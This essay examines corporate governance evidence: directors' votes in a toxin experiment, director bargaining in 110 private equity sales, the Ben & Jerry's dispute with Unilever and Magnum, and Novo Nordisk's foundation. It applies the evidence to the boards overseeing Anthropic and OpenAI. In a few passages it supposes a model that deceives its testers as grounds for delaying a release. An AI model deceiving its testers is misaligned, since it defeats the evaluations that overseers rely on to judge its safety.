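Almost all the directors who had decided as board members said they voted as they did because of their legal duty to shareholders. One said, "I cannot violate my responsibility to owners". Most of them were also upset by the harm, so they had not overlooked it. *Shareholderism*, a study of board members' values, cites an older survey of directors at large American companies, which similarly found that directors could feel trapped by their traditional legal responsibility to shareholders.

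The directors probably had more legal freedom than they thought. Under the business judgment rule, a real board could almost certainly have justified paying to control the second toxin, for example by citing the risk that neighbours would one day sue. Rose seems to share the directors' view of the law, and concludes that legislators would have to change it before boards behaved better. An easier first step would be for company lawyers to tell directors how much freedom they already have.

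The public benefit corporation may therefore be useful even apart from lawsuits, because its directors' duty to balance shareholders' interests with other interests removes the reason that directors in Rose's study gave for voting against their own consciences. A director at Anthropic or OpenAI can't honestly say that the law forbids a costly delay. The law doesn't forbid one at Meta or Alphabet either, but directors there may be more likely to believe that it does.

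The two halves may also have differed because the partners were spending their own money, while the board members were spending other people's. A decent person might be more willing to be generous with their own. If so, a new legal form would change decisions by less than the gap Rose found. The partners may also have wanted to look good. When Rose asked how most other partners would vote, only eight of the 17 expected them to control the toxin, though that is still far more than the one board member in 17 who expected colleagues on a board to do so.

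Rose also ruled out the argument a cautious board would normally make, that caution is good for profits. The directors read that lawyers, accountants and independent actuaries had already taken public reactions into account and still expected lower profits. In the March example, nobody can calculate so precisely what a deceptive model would cost the company, so directors who want a delay can say in good faith that it will pay for itself.

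One director in the experiment did that. He was the only board member to vote against profit in both cases, and he said the estimates were probably wrong because they left out the long-term effects of harming people. He was also the only one who served as a social responsibility officer, a director whose job was to tell colleagues how their decisions affect the public. He believed this position gave him some legal protection. This is weak evidence, because he is only one person and someone with his views may be more likely to take such a job. Still, his case is a reason to consider giving at least one director explicit responsibility for safety, as OpenAI's Foundation has done with Zico Kolter.

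### What directors obtained when they sold their companies

More than 30 American states, but not Delaware, have "constituency statutes", which let directors consider workers, customers and communities when they decide whether to sell the company. Legislators adopted most of these statutes in the 1980s and 1990s, after a wave of hostile takeovers. Labour unions supported the statutes in the hope of preventing layoffs.

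*For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2021) checked whether directors used this freedom. It examined 110 sales of listed companies to private equity firms in 17 of these states between 2000 and 2019. Private equity firms buy companies to resell them at a profit and often cut jobs, so a director who cared about workers had good reason to ask the buyer to protect them.

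The directors could bargain. The typical sale took almost six months from first contact to signature, and in 78% of cases the price rose before signing. The table shows what each group got. The payments are totals for all of a company's executives or all of its outside directors.

| Group | What the sale gave them |
|---|---|
| Shareholders | A median of 25% above the earlier share price |
| Executives | A median of $13.1 million for their shares and $8.1 million in other payments |
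| Outside directors | A median of $8.1 million for their shares and $1 million in other payments |
| Employees | Limits on layoffs in 3% of sales; pay protection for those the buyer kept, usually for a year, in 68% |
| Local communities | A promise to keep the headquarters in 8% of sales, and to continue local investment or donations in 4% |
| Customers | One promise, in one sale, to respect an existing privacy policy |
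| Suppliers, creditors and the environment | Nothing |

Even these promises were weak, because in 94% of the sales the contract expressly stopped employees and other outsiders from enforcing it. Under such a contract, if a buyer promised to keep the headquarters in town and moved it a year later, nobody in town could sue.

The researchers attribute the results to incentives. Directors and executives owned shares, so they gained from a higher price. They would have gained nothing from protecting workers, which might have lowered the price. The researchers also tested several other explanations. If directors had feared that a court would make them seek the best price, as Delaware's *Revlon* decision requires, they should have done more for workers in the six states whose courts had rejected that rule, but 95% of the 58 sales there had no limits on layoffs. If directors had feared that shareholders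 would vote against a lower price, they should have asked for more protection for workers in the sales that shareholders approved by a wide margin at a high premium, but they almost never did. Workers also got no more in the 16 most recent sales, from 2017 to 2019, although business leaders were by then talking a great deal about serving everyone.

The study can't count the sales that directors refused because they worried about workers. Bebchuk and colleagues reply that such directors would normally have negotiated protections instead of giving up everybody's gains, and that some of those protections should appear in the contracts. This is a good answer, but a director who doubted the buyer would keep a promise might reasonably have refused to sell at all. The study is therefore better evidence about directors who have decided to sell than about directors in general.

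Other scholars have defended giving directors this freedom, mostly in reply to an earlier article by Bebchuk and Tallarita that makes the same argument about incentives. *On the Promise of Stakeholder Governance* argues that business leaders already have to pay too much attention to share prices and quarterly earnings, and that keeping the present system is unacceptable. Elhauge (2021), in *The Inevitability and Desirability of the Corporate Discretion to Advance Stakeholder Interests*, calls the freedom inevitable and desirable. He is surely right that it is hard to avoid, because judges who don't second-guess directors can't stop them from quietly favouring the public. But directors can have this freedom and seldom use it, and neither reply changes the numbers from the 110 sales.

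Scholars also dispute whether such freedom makes regulation less likely. The law professor Aneil Kovvali rejects what he calls the "stark choice hypothesis", the idea that companies' internal reforms get in the way of laws. *The Perils of Reforming Corporate Law to Favor Stakeholders* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), by scholars he had criticised, replies that they oppose only a change to corporate law, not voluntary efforts by companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for national safety rules, which is some evidence for Kovvali's side. But a politician could still cite Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's committee as a reason not to regulate the companies.

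Directors had worse incentives in these sales than they would in most decisions about releasing a model. Selling directors usually leave, and at least one outside director got a seat on the new board in only 16% of the sales, so most didn't have to deal with what happened to the workers afterwards. Directors who approve a dangerous model normally stay, and have to face the lawsuits and headlines if it does harm. They also have less to gain from a single launch than from a sale at 25% above the market price.

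The warning about permission does carry over. A constituency statute permits directors to consider the public but gives them no reason to do so. Anthropic created its trust to correct this weakness, but the trust still depends on the directors it chooses, who may own shares. If an AI company were sold, its board would be in much the same position as the boards in the study. Anyone who wanted the buyer to keep testing models properly would need to put that in the contract and name somebody who could enforce it.

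Listed public benefit corporations would be a closer comparison, because their directors are required, not just allowed, to balance shareholders' interests with other interests. But their record is short. Veeva Systems, one of the largest, converted only in 2021. A study of how their boards act when those interests conflict and a lot of money is at stake would have very few cases to examine.

### Ben & Jerry's

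The board of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's put the company's mission ahead of sales. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, the merger agreement set up an independent board with authority over the social mission. The agreement also gave the board authority to protect the brand, according to a lawsuit the company later filed, which Fortune (2022) described. Unilever controlled the rest of the business.

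The arrangement lasted about two decades without a public break. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank because sales there conflicted with its values. Unilever responded in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to a local businessman, Avi Zinger, who would continue those sales. Ben & Jerry's sued its parent company to stop the deal.

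Unilever and the independent board settled later that year. The ice cream stayed on sale, so the board did not get the outcome it had sued for. In return, Unilever promised $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal (Fortune, 2024).

In November 2024 Ben & Jerry's sued again, saying Unilever had censored its statements and blocked some of the donations. The plaintiffs say Unilever then acted against people on the board's side. A timeline in BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026) says Unilever began removing the chief executive, Dave Stever, in March 2025, audited the Ben & Jerry's Foundation in April and investigated Mittal in the autumn. Unilever denies censoring Ben & Jerry's and says Stever resigned voluntarily. In this dispute the chief executive appears to have sided with the mission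 board, and the pressure came from the owner.

The owner finally won by changing the rules on who could serve on Ben & Jerry's board. Unilever spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. A new nine-year limit on directors' service, applied retroactively, ended the terms of three directors, including Mittal, who had joined the board in 2008. By late January 2026 six of the eight directors had left, and the remaining two had links to Magnum and Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

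Magnum called the changes "wholly aligned with the merger agreement", according to ARY News. Nine years is a common limit for independent directors in Britain, and there are good reasons to limit terms. But the new rule counted years already served, so it removed the board's leader during a lawsuit against the people who benefited from the rule.

Magnum also controlled the money. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which makes the company's charitable grants, asked to join the lawsuit in December 2025 after approved funding stopped, as McQuiston (2026) reported in *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*. Magnum said it remained committed to funding the foundation.

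On 21 August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. Stempel reported in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* that under the "plain meaning" of the merger agreement, neither the independent directors nor the foundation could sue on the company's behalf, even over who joined or left the board. The directors could still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue $4.5 million in missed payments. Magnum, quoted by Just Food, pointed out that the judge had not decided whether the surviving claims were justified. The directors may still win something, but by the time of the ruling others had been running the company without them for months.

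A critic told Fortune that the directors "couldn't easily be removed," and the owners took more than four years after the West Bank decision to remove them. They succeeded because the agreement gave the independent board authority over the mission but no secure way to defend its own seats.

Anthropic's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation are much better protected, because they can go to court to enforce their agreements. But a rule about who may serve, such as an age limit or a new definition of independence, can look routine and still force directors off a board. Anthropic's trustees and the attorneys general who supervise OpenAI's nonprofit should treat any such change as a possible attempt to take control.

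Ben & Jerry's was also a small, wholly owned part of a large company. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's Foundation each have power over a whole company, so DeepMind is the closer parallel. Ben & Jerry's owners got their way even though it had in writing something like the independence that DeepMind's managers wanted from Google.

Unilever's shareholders could reasonably question whether the West Bank was relevant to an ice cream business, but a board that delays an AI model because the model deceives its testers is dealing with a fault in the product. That board should therefore get more support from customers and investors. It would probably lose some of that support if it used the same powers on political questions unrelated to safety.

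### When a foundation has the votes

Unlike the board of Ben & Jerry's, the charitable Novo Nordisk Foundation has enough votes to choose a company's directors. It owns a little over a quarter of the shares in the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk but has about 77% of the votes. In October 2025 it disagreed with the company's board about how many directors to replace. The chair and six other directors announced that they would leave, and the foundation's chair took over as chair of the company's board.

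Nobody had to sue, and the staff did not revolt, as OpenAI's did in 2023. But the foundation used its votes because it thought the board had been too slow to respond to competition in the American market for weight-loss drugs, not to make the company more careful. A foundation may care about its company's income as much as any investor does, because that income pays for its grants.

The OpenAI Foundation could replace the commercial company's board just as quickly. It also relies on OpenAI's value to pay for its charitable work, and could come to see a slow release as taking money from medical research. Most of its directors also sit on the company's board, so if the Foundation wanted a more cautious board, they would have to consider replacing themselves.
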